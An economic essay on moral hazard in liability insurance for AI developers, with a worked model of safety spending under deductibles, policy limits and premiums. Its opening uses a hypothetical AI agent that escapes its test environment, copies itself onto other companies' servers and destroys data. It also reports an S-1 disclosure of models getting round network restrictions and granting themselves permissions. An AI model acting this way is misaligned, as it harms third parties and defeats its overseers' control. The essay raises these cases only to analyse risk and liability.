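# Moral hazard in insuring AI developers: small deductibles, reputation and expected bailouts

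## What liability insurance does and what AI developers can buy

In exchange for a premium, a liability insurer pays the damages its customer owes to people the customer has harmed. Drivers, hospitals and airlines buy this insurance, and so do companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It protects a firm from a loss that might ruin it and gives victims someone to collect from. It also creates moral hazard, because a firm that bears only part of a loss has less reason to prevent it. How much this matters for AI depends on who would pay after a serious accident, and at present insurers would pay very little.

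Suppose a developer is testing a new AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks on a computer without step-by-step instructions. The agent gets past the barriers around its test environment, copies itself onto other companies' servers and wrecks data and systems there before engineers stop it. The damage comes to $10 billion and falls on firms and hospitals that never bought anything from the developer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) gives a similar case as an example of a catastrophic AI accident. Damage on this scale is hypothetical, but the mechanism is less so. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files in the United States before it sells shares to the public, discloses that models have got round network restrictions and given themselves permissions nobody had granted.

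Who pays the $10 billion?

### From the accident to the bill

Liability insurance pays only when the customer is liable, meaning it has a legal duty to pay for harm. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) describes four grounds for liability in US law: negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care; products liability for defective goods; strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, which requires no proof of carelessness; and an employer's liability for its staff, which courts might extend to AI agents. Courts have largely yet to decide how far each applies to AI developers. Some bills before Congress would add new grounds. The NO FAKES Act, for example, would create liability for certain unauthorised digital copies of a person's voice or likeness (Steptoe, *Federal AI Legislative Tracker*, 2026), but not for harm caused by an escaped AI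 agent.

Suppose a court holds an AI developer liable for all of a $10 billion loss. The developer has already paid its insurer a premium, the price of the cover. (A risk-based premium is lower when the insurer sees the developer taking more care.) The developer pays the first part of the loss, called the deductible or retention. The insurer then pays up to the policy limit, and the developer owes the rest. With a $10 million deductible and a $300 million limit (about what OpenAI reportedly holds), the developer would owe $9.69 billion on top of the deductible.

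On those terms the developer owes about 97% of the damage and the insurer 3%. With a limit of $10 billion, the developer would owe only its $10 million deductible, or 0.1% of the damage. Concerns about moral hazard are strongest for a policy like that, which nobody sells today.

Even the $300 million is uncertain, because policies contain exclusions, which are clauses that rule out cover for certain kinds of loss. Trout thinks developers' existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. If an AI agent took down a power grid, the insurer could therefore owe nothing. Policies also cap what the insurer pays for any single error, however many people sue over it, and this cap is far below the total for the policy period. In Trout's example, a firm with a $5 million cap per claim faces 50 lawsuits over one data breach, and the insurer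 pays at most $5 million for all of them combined.

Product accidents hurt a firm's own customers, while third-party accidents hurt outsiders. Customers can demand warranties, compare sellers and leave, so a careless seller loses business even where the courts do nothing. Outsiders can rely only on the law, but no contract limits what they can claim. OpenAI's standard business terms cap what it owes a customer at the fees that customer paid over the previous twelve months, except for intellectual-property claims, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. A customer whose systems an AI agent wrecked might therefore recover a year's fees, while a hospital with no contract could claim for all of its harm, so the largest claims would probably come from outsiders. Families of victims of the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting have already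 brought a negligence claim against OpenAI, alleging that it failed to act on warnings from its automated safety systems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*.

The developer could have lowered the risk by taking more care, which means spending money and effort to make an accident less likely or less severe. For example, it could have put tighter barriers around the test, had more people watch the logs, or set up a faster way to shut the agent down. It could also have run fewer tests of powerful agents. Economists call the amount of testing its activity level and distinguish it from care, much as how many miles a person drives is distinct from how cautiously they drive. Trout concentrates on care because insurers often find it harder to assess than activity level, which makes it hard to reward.

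### What insurers sell in late 2026

The big developers hold the usual corporate policies, which were not written with escaped agents in mind. Commercial general liability insurance covers bodily injury and damage to physical property, but the agent in the example destroyed data. Technology errors-and-omissions insurance covers faulty work, such as an agent writing a bug into a client's code, but the hospitals were not clients. Some cyber policies might pay when a developer's agent opens a security hole in somebody else's system, though Trout calls that unusual. An insurer would have grounds to dispute a claim under each of the three.

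An insurer that disputes an AI claim might still lose, because US courts tend to side with the policyholder when a policy's wording is ambiguous. Most existing cover for AI is "silent", meaning that the policy neither includes nor excludes AI losses. The broker Aon puts more than 90% of insured AI risk in this category, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Brokers expect silent cover to pay for most of the AI losses seen so far, such as those from chatbots' false statements or copyright claims, so small accidents are probably insured for now.

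Insurers are moving to end that. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for the US market, published optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest general liability form, CG 40 47, removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury arising from generative AI, according to National Law Review. A narrower form, CG 40 48, removes only personal and advertising injury coverage, and CG 35 08 applies to the part of a policy that covers products and completed work. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted no state filings in mid-2025 and 4,078 by the end of July 2026, across 49 states and the District of Columbia. Of these, 2,369 were already in force. CSIS reports that state commissioners had approved more than 80%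 of insurers' requests to exclude AI by April.

Filing an exclusion gives an insurer the option to attach it to policies, so these numbers measure permission more than use. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) points out that how many insurers will use the option may stay unclear until policies come up for renewal. AIG, one of the insurers that filed, has said it has no current plans to apply the clause. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that excluding AI would be a step backward and that it will advise clients to look elsewhere. The count is also indirect evidence about AI developers, since 3,955 of the 4,078 records concern lines that contractors and small businesses commonly carry. Still, the trend is especially bad for AI developers, because a generative AI exclusion would leave little cover for a company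 whose whole business is generative AI, while a building contractor would lose only a small part of its cover.

A handful of insurers instead sell policies written specifically for AI losses. The reinsurer Munich Re offers one that covers errors by AI models, with a limit of up to $50 million, and CSIS puts the highest limits in this specialist market at $25 million to $50 million per customer. A $50 million policy would cover half of one percent of the $10 billion accident. The terms may not suit AI developers either. Some of these policies cover only a model that the customer has declared in advance, and only for its declared purpose, according to Bloomberg Law, so an agent still in testing might well not be covered. Others exclude systems whose workings the customer can't explain, which could rule out large neural networks.

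The largest reported cover for a leading AI developer is OpenAI's, which was only about $300 million for emerging AI risks by October 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which relays the Financial Times. The figure is a year old and comes from unnamed people, so it may have changed. The same reporting gives no insured sum for Anthropic but says the company was using its own resources to help fund a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Both companies have considered setting aside investors' money against future claims. One way to do that is through a captive insurer, which a single firm owns and uses to insure itself. Unless the captive passes some of the risk on to outside reinsurers, the money at stake is still the firm's own.

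Developers may not be able to buy more cover. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal, in an article reprinted by Hindustan Times, that the biggest AI companies would willingly buy billions of dollars of cover and can afford it, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Kevin Kalinich of Aon has also said that the industry lacks the capacity for developers of frontier models. Both men work for firms that profit from demand for AI insurance, so their claims call for some caution, but Anthropic describes a similar limit from the buyer's side. It warns in its S-1 that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. The passage fits what Lewin-Smith and Kalinich report about available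 cover. It is weak evidence of how likely such an incident is, because companies list every risk they can think of in these filings, partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits.

Insurers lack a basis for pricing AI coverage, so the shortage isn't simply a lack of money. Some airlines and nuclear operators hold policies in the low billions, and Trout estimates that a company can combine several to reach the low tens of billions, at most $20 billion. CSIS lists losses from AI-generated false content that range from 812 Canadian dollars, for a discount that Air Canada's chatbot invented, to $25 million, which the engineering firm Arup lost to a deepfake of its executives. That range is too wide for an average to be of much use in pricing. Insurers also fear that one faulty model could produce thousands of linked claims at once, a risk they can't price. *The coverage gap*, from aicentral,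 reports that Kalinich thinks they could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company. Some industry officials have asked the US government to stand behind the largest losses.

### What the developers could pay themselves

With so little insurance available, most of the $10 billion would have to come from the developer. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, asked which developers could survive an unexpected liability of $20 billion. On figures from mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere would probably go bankrupt and pay their victims only part of what they owed, which makes them what lawyers call judgment-proof. Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, was a possible exception because it might have raised the money from investors.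 OpenAI, worth $300 billion, might or might not have survived.

Anthropic now has the money to pay for a large accident. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, quotes figures from the filing showing that the company held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, before its stock-market listing in November. Trout's $20 billion would take about 15% of the total, and the developer's share of the $10 billion accident about 7%. Anthropic's own money is therefore at risk in an accident of this size, and the insurance it can buy barely changes that.

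A larger accident would be harder to pay for, because the company has already committed much of this money. It owes around $450 billion under cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years, and it can't cancel most of them. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that one set of contracts, with SpaceXAI, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running. Rating agencies place the company's bonds one notch below investment grade. A $100 billion judgment would use up three quarters of the June reserves with those bills still to come, just when investors had the most reason to hold back.

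OpenAI is harder to judge because it is private and much of what outsiders know comes from people close to its funding rounds. It agreed a $122 billion round in March 2026, but $35 billion of that depends on OpenAI going public or reaching artificial general intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round*. *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) reports that investors valued it at $1.25 trillion in November. That is four times the valuation Trout used, but a valuation is not cash, and OpenAI is spending fast. Its adjusted operating loss for the third quarter was $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, which cites CNBC. The $10 billion accident would therefore cost it roughly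 what it already loses in three months. It could probably raise that sum while investors remain willing to fund it. If they were not, victims would find little physical property to sell. OpenAI had no debt in June, but it spent only $46 million a quarter on capital equipment, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*.

Trout's conclusion about the smaller developers still applies unless they have grown enormously since mid-2025. Mistral was then worth about $6 billion, less than the accident would have cost.

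## What moral hazard is and how to measure it

The insurance AI developers hold today is too small to reduce their incentive to be careful by much. A policy that paid nearly all of the $10 billion bill might reduce it a lot or hardly at all, depending on how the insurer set the premium. To work out which, we need a definition of moral hazard and a model simple enough to solve by hand.

### Where the idea comes from

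Moral hazard is a fall in care or a rise in risky activity because someone else bears part of the loss. Fire insurers in the nineteenth century used the term for customers who might neglect a well-insured building or burn it down for the money. It entered economics largely through Kenneth Arrow's *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963). Arrow pointed out that insurance works best against events the customer can't influence, and that few events are completely outside the customer's control. A house fire is mostly bad luck, but carelessness makes one more likely. His main concern was medicine, where patients and doctors use more treatment when an insurer is paying.

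Mark Pauly argued in *The Economics of Moral Hazard* (1968) that using more medical care when insured is ordinary economic behaviour and has little to do with morals. A fully insured patient gains from any treatment that helps, however slightly, while everyone who pays premiums shares the cost. Premiums would fall if everyone used less care, but no patient gains by cutting back alone. Full insurance can therefore leave its buyers worse off, and Pauly concluded that some risks may be better left uninsured.

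Arrow and Pauly wrote mostly about spending after a misfortune. For an AI developer, prevention is what matters, and Steven Shavell analysed it in *On Moral Hazard and Insurance* (1979). In his model, the customer chooses how much to spend on avoiding a loss, and the insurer chooses the premium and how much of the loss to cover. If the insurer can observe care perfectly and at no cost, it charges careless customers more, and the best policy covers the whole loss. If it can't observe care at all, the best policy covers only part of the loss, which leaves the customer some reason to prevent it. Even then, Shavell found that a customer who dislikes risk does best with some cover.

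Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) studies contracts, including insurance, in which one party pays, another acts, and the payer sees the outcome but not the effort behind it. The paper shows that any additional signal, however noisy, can improve the contract if it carries information about effort that the outcome alone does not.

Moral hazard in this sense arises only when someone other than the person taking care bears part of the loss, and either cannot fully observe that care or cannot make the contract depend on it. An insurer that could watch every safety decision and immediately reprice the policy would face no moral hazard, even if it covered the entire loss.

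*AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System* (Ge and Zhu, 2023) applies this kind of model to a company whose software diagnoses illness from test samples. The company decides how much effort to put into collecting training data. More effort makes wrong diagnoses rarer, but the insurer sees only the resulting losses. The insurer sets the premium and the share of each loss it will pay. It has to offer terms the company will accept, and assume the company will then choose whatever effort suits it best. Part of the loss comes from unpredictability in the software that no effort can remove, so a bad year doesn't prove that the company was careless. The paper is theoretical, with one worked application, and contains no evidence on how insured AI companies behave.

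Liability insurance is probably more exposed to moral hazard than insurance on one's own property or health. A person with good health cover still doesn't want to break a leg. As Trout notes, harm to oneself always includes something that money can't make good, so insured people still take some care to avoid it. A developer insured against damage to strangers' computers has less reason of this kind to be careful.

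### Problems that look similar

Adverse selection also leaves insurers with more accidents than they expected, even if nobody changes their behaviour. Suppose one developer has a fixed 0.5% yearly chance of causing the $10 billion accident, another has a fixed 2% chance, and an insurer can't tell them apart. Covering $9.9 billion of the loss costs the insurer an average of about $50 million a year for the safer developer and $198 million for the riskier one. If it charges both the average, $124 million, the safer developer may well drop out, leaving the insurer with only the riskier one. Adverse selection comes from information hidden before the sale, whereas moral hazard comes from conduct hidden afterwards. Both can make insured firms look more accident-prone than uninsured ones, so a simple comparison of the two groups doesn't establish moral hazard.

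If courts decided that developers owe nothing for what an escaped agent does to strangers, a developer would have little financial reason to prevent that damage, whether or not it had insurance. The missing incentive would come from a gap in the law rather than from insurance. Trout deals with this by taking whatever liability the law imposes as the starting point and asking what insurance changes.

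Charity hazard arises when people expect free public help after a disaster. This expectation reduces care just as insurance does, but the government collects no premium in advance and has often promised nothing, so it has no contract through which to demand precautions.

Judgment-proofness, the inability to pay the full damages owed, is the problem related to moral hazard that matters most for smaller developers. If a company's assets are worth $1 billion, a $10 billion accident costs it no more than a $1 billion accident would. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that such a company takes too little care and does too much of the risky activity. The company also has little reason to buy full liability insurance, because most of the premium would pay for protecting other people. Compulsory insurance solves the problem if the insurer can observe how much care the company takes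 and set the premium accordingly, but can make it worse if the insurer can't.

Trout cites two empirical studies of environmental harm as strong evidence that companies respond to this limit. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins (1990) found that small companies multiplied in hazardous industries, where a large parent company would otherwise face the claims. Judson Boomhower (2019) found that environmental outcomes improved after Texas required oil and gas drillers to arrange cover. In theory, though, a nearly bankrupt company could also spend too much on care. Randolph Beard pointed out that care is partly free to such a company, because its victims would otherwise have collected some of the money it spends. This discount is negligible for rare disasters. If the chance of an accident is 2%, the discount is about 2%.

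### What claimants can collect from Character.AI

Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to artificial characters, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Families had sued it, alleging that its chatbots contributed to the suicides of two children and harmed others. In January, the company and its co-defendant Google agreed in principle to settle several of these cases on undisclosed terms, and the filings contained no admission of liability (Fortune, 2026). When it filed for bankruptcy, Character.AI had preliminary settlements with five families, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*. These settlements were neither final nor paid, according to *Character.AI ist insolvent*, on the German site F-NEWS, which relayed Reuters.

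Character.AI estimated its assets and its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million each (BNN Bloomberg, *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, sells assets to Disney for US$20 million*, 2026). An auction has since produced two proposed sales. A new company backed by the venture fund Octave would pay $24.7 million in cash for the app and the business, and Disney would pay $20 million for a technology licence (CNA, *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*). A judge had not approved either sale by December 3, when state attorneys general asked to delay the sale hearing by a week (Geoghegan, *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*, 2026).

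The families can't simply bring their claims against whoever buys Character.AI's assets. The company is asking to sell the assets free of existing claims as far as the law allows, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The National Law Review's *From Chatbots to Chapter 11* explains that bankruptcy generally halts private lawsuits against the company and moves past injuries into a claims process, where the families compete with other creditors for the sale proceeds. The claims may also have reduced those proceeds. Before the bankruptcy, the company's banker approached 28 possible buyers and found that the lawsuits and investigations were a serious obstacle to a deal. State regulators are in a better position because they can usually still seek orders against harmful practices, even when they can't collect money.

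The settlement sums are secret, so it isn't known what share of their losses the families will recover. It is also unclear how much Google will pay, or whether any insurer will contribute. The case therefore shows a limit on what a small AI company can pay, but not whether that limit will leave some of the families' losses uncovered. The lawsuits weren't the only cause of the collapse. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month and blamed computing and staff costs as well as legal expenses. The two sales together would cover about five months of losses at that rate.

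Investors valued the company at $1 billion in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). The proposed sales come to less than 5% of that, so a start-up's valuation is a poor guide to what its victims could collect. It may be a better guide to what the owners could lose, since an accident that destroys a thriving company costs them its whole value, including the part that no creditor receives. A start-up with few assets might therefore take somewhat more care than its assets alone would lead us to expect.

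### A worked example

The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody knows the real chance of a $10 billion AI accident or how quickly it falls as safety spending rises.

Suppose that the developer's chance of causing the accident in any one year is

p(x) = 2% × e^(−x/50)

where x is what it spends on care that year, in millions of dollars. If it spends nothing the chance is 2%. Every extra $35 million or so halves the chance, so each further million buys less safety than the last. The 2% already reflects whatever the developer does for other reasons, such as keeping its customers happy, which means that "zero care" here is zero extra spending on preventing this accident.

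Call the amount the developer itself expects to lose if the accident happens its stake, S. Each year it chooses x to make the following total as small as possible:

x + p(x) × S

The sum is the cost of care plus the developer's own expected loss. An extra million dollars of care is worth spending if it cuts the expected loss by more than a million. Starting from zero, the first million lowers the chance by about 0.04 percentage points (2% divided by 50). For a developer with a stake of $2.5 billion, that saves $1 million, so it just breaks even. A developer with a smaller stake would lose money on even the first million and spends nothing. One with a larger stake keeps spending until the saving from one more million has fallen to a million. In symbols, with S in millions of dollars, that point is where

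1 = (S / 2,500) × e^(−x/50)

and solving for x gives

x = 50 × ln(S / $2.5 billion)

or zero when S is below $2.5 billion. Whenever S is above that threshold, the chance of the accident works out at $50 million divided by S.

A solvent developer with no insurance has a stake equal to the full $10 billion. It spends 50 × ln 4, or about $69 million a year, which lowers the chance of the accident to 0.5%. Economists would call this amount efficient because the developer bears all of the harm, so it stops spending when another million dollars would prevent less than a million dollars of total damage.

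Suppose the same developer now has a policy that pays everything above a $100 million deductible. The premium is flat, so it stays the same however careful the developer is. The developer's stake drops to $100 million, a twenty-fifth of the threshold, so it spends nothing on preventing the accident. The chance of an accident goes back up to 2%, four times what it was.

The developer, rather than the insurer, may be the one who loses by this. An insurer that foresees what will happen charges $198 million a year, 2% of the $9.9 billion it covers. With another $2 million for the expected cost of the deductible, the developer pays $200 million a year. Uninsured, it would have paid about $119 million on average: $69 million for care and $50 million in expected damages. The developer would promise to be careful in return for a cheaper policy, but an insurer that can't check has no reason to believe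 it. This is the bad bargain Pauly described, in a different industry. A solvent developer that cared only about average costs would turn the policy down, so there would have to be another reason to buy it, such as investors' fear of ruin or a law that requires cover.

The insurer would learn little about a developer's care by waiting to see whether accidents happen. A developer that takes no care still has an 82% chance of getting through ten years without the accident, against 95% for one that spends $69 million a year on care. Holmström's result matters in practice here because, when the main outcome is so rare, any other evidence of care is very useful, such as records of near misses or of how many people watch the test logs.

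### What goes into the stake

Real developers fall somewhere between no insurance and full cover. They might also expect the government to help, or fear losing their customers. All of this fits into one formula for the stake:

S = D + mL + (1 − q)E + R

- D is the deductible.
- L is the insured layer, the part of the loss that the insurer pays.
- m is the share of L that comes back to the developer through its premium as its care changes.
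- E is the loss above the policy limit that the developer could pay from its own money.
- q is the share of E that the developer expects the government to take off its hands.
- R is the uninsured loss of reputation, such as the profit from customers who leave.

The least familiar term is m. Suppose the insurer charges a fixed fee plus m times the claims it expects, given the care the developer is actually taking. The developer's yearly cost is then x, plus the fee, plus p(x) times everything in the formula. The fee doesn't affect the choice of x because it is the same whatever the developer does. The rest of the premium changes with the developer's care, which puts mL back into the stake.

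With a flat premium, m is 0 and the developer ignores the insured layer when deciding how much to spend on care. When m is 1, the premium falls by the full expected value of the claims that care prevents. With the same $100 million deductible and $9.9 billion insured layer, the developer's stake is then $10 billion again, so it spends $69 million on care and the chance returns to 0.5%. The size of the deductible no longer matters, because the developer pays for carelessness through either the deductible or the premium.

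A premium can be correct on average and still have an m of 0. The $198 million premium above is just enough for the insurer to break even, but the developer can't lower it by being careful. How an insurer might learn enough to raise m is a separate and harder problem.

Here is how several cases compare, leaving out reputation and government help:

| Developer and policy | Stake | Yearly care | Yearly chance of accident |
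|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent, no insurance | $10 billion | $69 million | 0.5% |
| Solvent, $300 million limit above a $10 million deductible, flat premium | $9.7 billion | $68 million | 0.52% |
| Solvent, full cover above a $100 million deductible, flat premium | $0.1 billion | zero | 2% |
| Solvent, same full cover, m = 1 | $10 billion | $69 million | 0.5% |
| $5 billion in assets, no insurance | $5 billion | $35 million | 1% |
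| $1 billion in assets, no insurance | $1 billion | zero | 2% |

An insurance policy roughly as large as OpenAI's reported cover reduces spending on care by a negligible $1.5 million or so a year. An uninsured company with $1 billion in assets takes as little care to prevent this accident as a rich company with nearly complete cover.

The model assumes that the developer is risk-neutral, so it treats a 1% chance of losing $10 billion as equivalent to a certain loss of $100 million. Managers might spend more than the formula predicts if they fear for the company's survival, or less if they are overconfident about their own systems. The model also includes only one developer, so it ignores the possibility that rivals gain ground while the developer slows down to run safety checks. Finally, it fixes the amount of testing, so it covers the developer's level of care but not its activity level.

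The example also assumes that care affects only the probability of an accident, not its size. That is unrealistic for precautions such as a faster shutdown procedure, which would limit the damage after an agent had escaped. A developer with a fixed deductible and a flat premium has even less reason to pay for those precautions, because once the loss passes $100 million, it owes the same amount whether the total is $1 billion or $10 billion. The exact figures in the example matter less than the comparisons between them, though some of those comparisons also depend on the shape of the curve. If the first few million dollars of care were far more effective than the example assumes, a developer with a small stake would spend something instead of nothing.

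### What insurance adds

Moral hazard is only part of a policy's effect on safety. An insurer also has money at risk and may protect it by, for example, inspecting policyholders or refusing to cover careless ones. Trout calls the result a net regulatory effect when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard and insurance brings care closer to the efficient level, and a net hazard effect when the moral hazard is stronger. Both effects are relative to how the same developer would behave without insurance, under whatever pressure the courts, its customers and its own interests already put on it.

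The same policy can have opposite effects on different developers. Suppose a policy gives full cover above a $100 million deductible and m is one half, so that premiums reflect care only partly. The developer's stake is then $0.1 billion plus half of $9.9 billion, or $5.05 billion. With that stake, it spends about $35 million a year on care, and the chance of the accident is about 1%. The solvent developer would have spent $69 million if uninsured, so the policy has a net hazard effect on it, but the company with $1 billion in assets would have spent nothing, so the effect there is net regulatory.

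The smaller company wouldn't buy the policy voluntarily. Without insurance, it has a 2% chance each year of losing its $1 billion, an expected loss of $20 million, while a break-even premium would be around $98 million. This is why Trout argues that judgment-proof companies will insure only if the law requires it. A mandate with a flat premium could backfire, as Shavell warned in 1986. It wouldn't make the company with $1 billion more careful, though its victims would be compensated, and it would cut the spending on care of the company with $5 billion from $35 million to zero.

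Reputation and expected rescue complicate the comparison because they can distort care before a developer buys insurance. A developer that fears losing its customers may stand to lose more than the harm itself, and so spend more on care than the efficient $69 million. One that expects a government rescue may spend nothing, even though it is uninsured and formally liable for the full loss. If an insurer then sold that developer full cover at a flat premium, its spending on care would still be zero. Anyone who compared that with the efficient $69 million would wrongly attribute the shortfall to the policy, when the expected rescue had already caused it.

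## Why a small deductible leaves little reason to take care

Insurers have long used deductibles to keep customers careful. A driver who pays the first $500 of any repair has a reason to park carefully, even though the insurer would replace a wrecked car. But an AI developer with a $100 million deductible would pay only 1% of the losses from a $10 billion accident.

The case against relying on deductibles to prevent catastrophes runs as follows:

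1. A deductible encourages care only by leaving part of the loss with the insured.
2. Its pull depends on how large that part is beside the loss that care could prevent.
3. Commercial deductibles are a small fraction of a catastrophic loss.
4. Therefore, deductibles barely affect how much care companies take against catastrophes.

The research memo *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* argues that a well-designed mandate would improve safety, but warns that deductibles set too low for the size of the event can leave moral hazard intact.

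In the worked example, a developer with full cover above a $100 million deductible spends nothing on preventing the accident. It still spends nothing with a $2.5 billion deductible. With a $5 billion deductible, it spends about $35 million a year on prevention, which halves the chance of the accident from 2% to 1%.

The zeros depend on the curve the example assumes, but a small deductible leaves little reason to take care whatever the curve. At a 2% yearly chance, a $100 million deductible costs the developer $2 million a year on average. The developer would never pay more than that for care, even if it removed the danger completely and saved society as a whole an average of $200 million a year. It would buy a $1 million precaution only if that cut the yearly chance by at least a full percentage point. A developer with the whole $10 billion at stake would buy it for a cut of a hundredth of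 a point. If the cut falls between those two amounts, the precaution is worth its cost to society, but the developer with the small deductible won't buy it.

### Why the policy limit matters more

The argument is incomplete because it leaves out the policy limit, the most the insurer will pay. A small deductible is all the developer stands to lose only if the insurer pays everything above it.

Suppose the $100 million deductible sits below $2 billion of cover. The developer pays the first $100 million of the $10 billion loss, the insurer pays the next $2 billion, and the developer pays the remaining $7.9 billion. Its stake is $8 billion, and it spends about $58 million a year on care. With a $1 billion deductible and the same cover, the developer would pay $1 billion below the insurer's layer and $7 billion above it, which is again $8 billion. So when a loss exceeds the whole policy and the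 firm can pay the excess, its stake depends only on how much the insurer pays, not on the size of the deductible.

The table below shows what happens as that amount grows, for a solvent developer with a flat premium. The last column is the cost of care plus the average yearly damage, no matter who pays for the damage.

| Insurer pays | Developer's stake | Yearly care | Yearly chance of accident | Care plus average damage |
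|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10 billion | $69 million | 0.5% | $119 million |
| $2 billion | $8 billion | $58 million | 0.63% | $121 million |
| $5 billion | $5 billion | $35 million | 1% | $135 million |
| $7.5 billion | $2.5 billion | zero | 2% | $200 million |
| $9.9 billion | $0.1 billion | zero | 2% | $200 million |

The first $2 billion of cover does little harm. It makes the accident a quarter more likely but raises the total cost by only about $1.3 million a year, because the developer first drops the precautions that were barely worth taking. The harm builds up as the cover approaches the size of the loss. OpenAI's reported $300 million of cover is small enough to do little harm, whatever the deductible.

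Precautions that limit the damage follow the same pattern. With $2 billion of cover, a developer that shuts the agent down early and cuts the damage from $10 billion to $5 billion saves $5 billion. Further savings go to the insurer only once the damage is below $2.1 billion. In a $1 billion accident, this developer has just $100 million at stake, so the policy discourages care against moderately large accidents more than against enormous ones. How much that matters depends on whether the same precautions prevent both.

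Trout thinks an insurance mandate with limits of around $100 million would achieve little, and prefers one of $2 billion or more for the few developers at the frontier. In the example, with a flat premium, the smaller mandate would barely reduce a solvent developer's spending on care, while the larger would cut it by about $11 million a year. Trout expects an insurer with $2 billion or more at risk to do enough monitoring and research to more than make up for that cut, which in the example would not take much.

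A much larger mandate would require the insurer to cover far more. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has written several proposals on AI liability, said in episode 28 of the podcast AXRP (2024) that policies tend to max out at around $10 billion, but that regulators should find out how much the market can cover. Other investors might supply some of the money. Reti and Weil (2026) suggest in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* that regulators could require developers to issue catastrophe bonds as a condition of their licence. Investors would put up collateral and receive regular payments from the developer, and they would lose money if a defined AI catastrophe happened. Such a bond would affect the developer's incentives in the same way as insurance. Investors would bear losses in the developer's place, which would leave it less reason to take care unless its payments rose when it was less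 careful.

All of this assumes a developer that can pay what the policy doesn't. Consider a company with $5 billion in assets. Uninsured, it would lose all $5 billion in the accident. With $2 billion of cover it would still owe $8 billion and still lose everything, so its stake and its care stay where they were, while its victims collect $7 billion instead of $5 billion. For this company, the first $5 billion of cover is free of moral hazard. Beyond that, every extra billion protects the company's own money. With $9 billion of cover its stake is down to $1 billion, and it stops spending on care. (This ignores the cost of the premium and the value of the company's future profits.)

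In a big enough disaster, any developer would owe more than it could pay. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, far more than any AI company could pay. However large its deductible, a company can't lose more than it has. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil proposes punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have gone much worse, so that the developer pays for the risk it took as well as the harm it did.

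### Three large corporate losses

Premise 3 is a claim about real policies, and three large cyber losses give some idea of the numbers. The figures for the credit bureau Equifax and the retailer Target come from the companies' financial filings. Those for the drug maker Merck come from its New Jersey court case against its insurers.

| Company and event | Deductible | Policy limit | Approximate loss | Deductible as share of loss |
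|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax, 2017 data breach | $7.5 million | $125 million | $1.4 billion | 0.5% |
| Target, 2013 data breach | $10 million | $100 million | $290 million | 3% |
| Merck, 2017 NotPetya attack | $150 million | $1.75 billion | $1.4 billion | 11% |

Equifax and Target each bore far more of their losses because of their policy limits than because of their deductibles. The deductibles were small compared with the losses, but the losses far exceeded what the insurers would pay. Equifax collected its full $125 million, about 9% of the total, and bore nearly all the rest. Target recovered $90 million and was left with roughly $200 million.

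Merck's policy is the only one of the three that fits the argument, because its limit was above the loss. On paper, the insurers owed everything beyond the first $150 million. They refused to pay, arguing that an exclusion for acts of war applied to NotPetya, malware that the US government attributed to the Russian military. A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023, and the remaining insurers settled in early 2024 on undisclosed terms. The case is still an imperfect guide to a developer insured against harm to strangers, because the property policy insured Merck against its own losses. A drug maker has plenty of reasons to keep its factories running whatever its insurance covers.

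These events became well known because they were so expensive, and their deductibles look especially small next to such large losses. They also don't show that insurance made anyone careless. If anything, Equifax shows that a company with a large stake can still fail to take care. It bore around nine tenths of a $1.4 billion loss, yet it had left a publicly known software flaw unpatched for months. Its managers either didn't think a loss on that scale was likely or thought someone had already fixed the flaw, and a bigger deductible wouldn't help with either problem.

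### Paying a share of every dollar

Under co-insurance, the insured pays a percentage of the loss instead of a fixed initial amount. Suppose the developer pays the $100 million deductible and then 20% of everything above it, with no upper limit on the cover. In the $10 billion accident it owes $2.08 billion, about twenty times as much as with the deductible alone.

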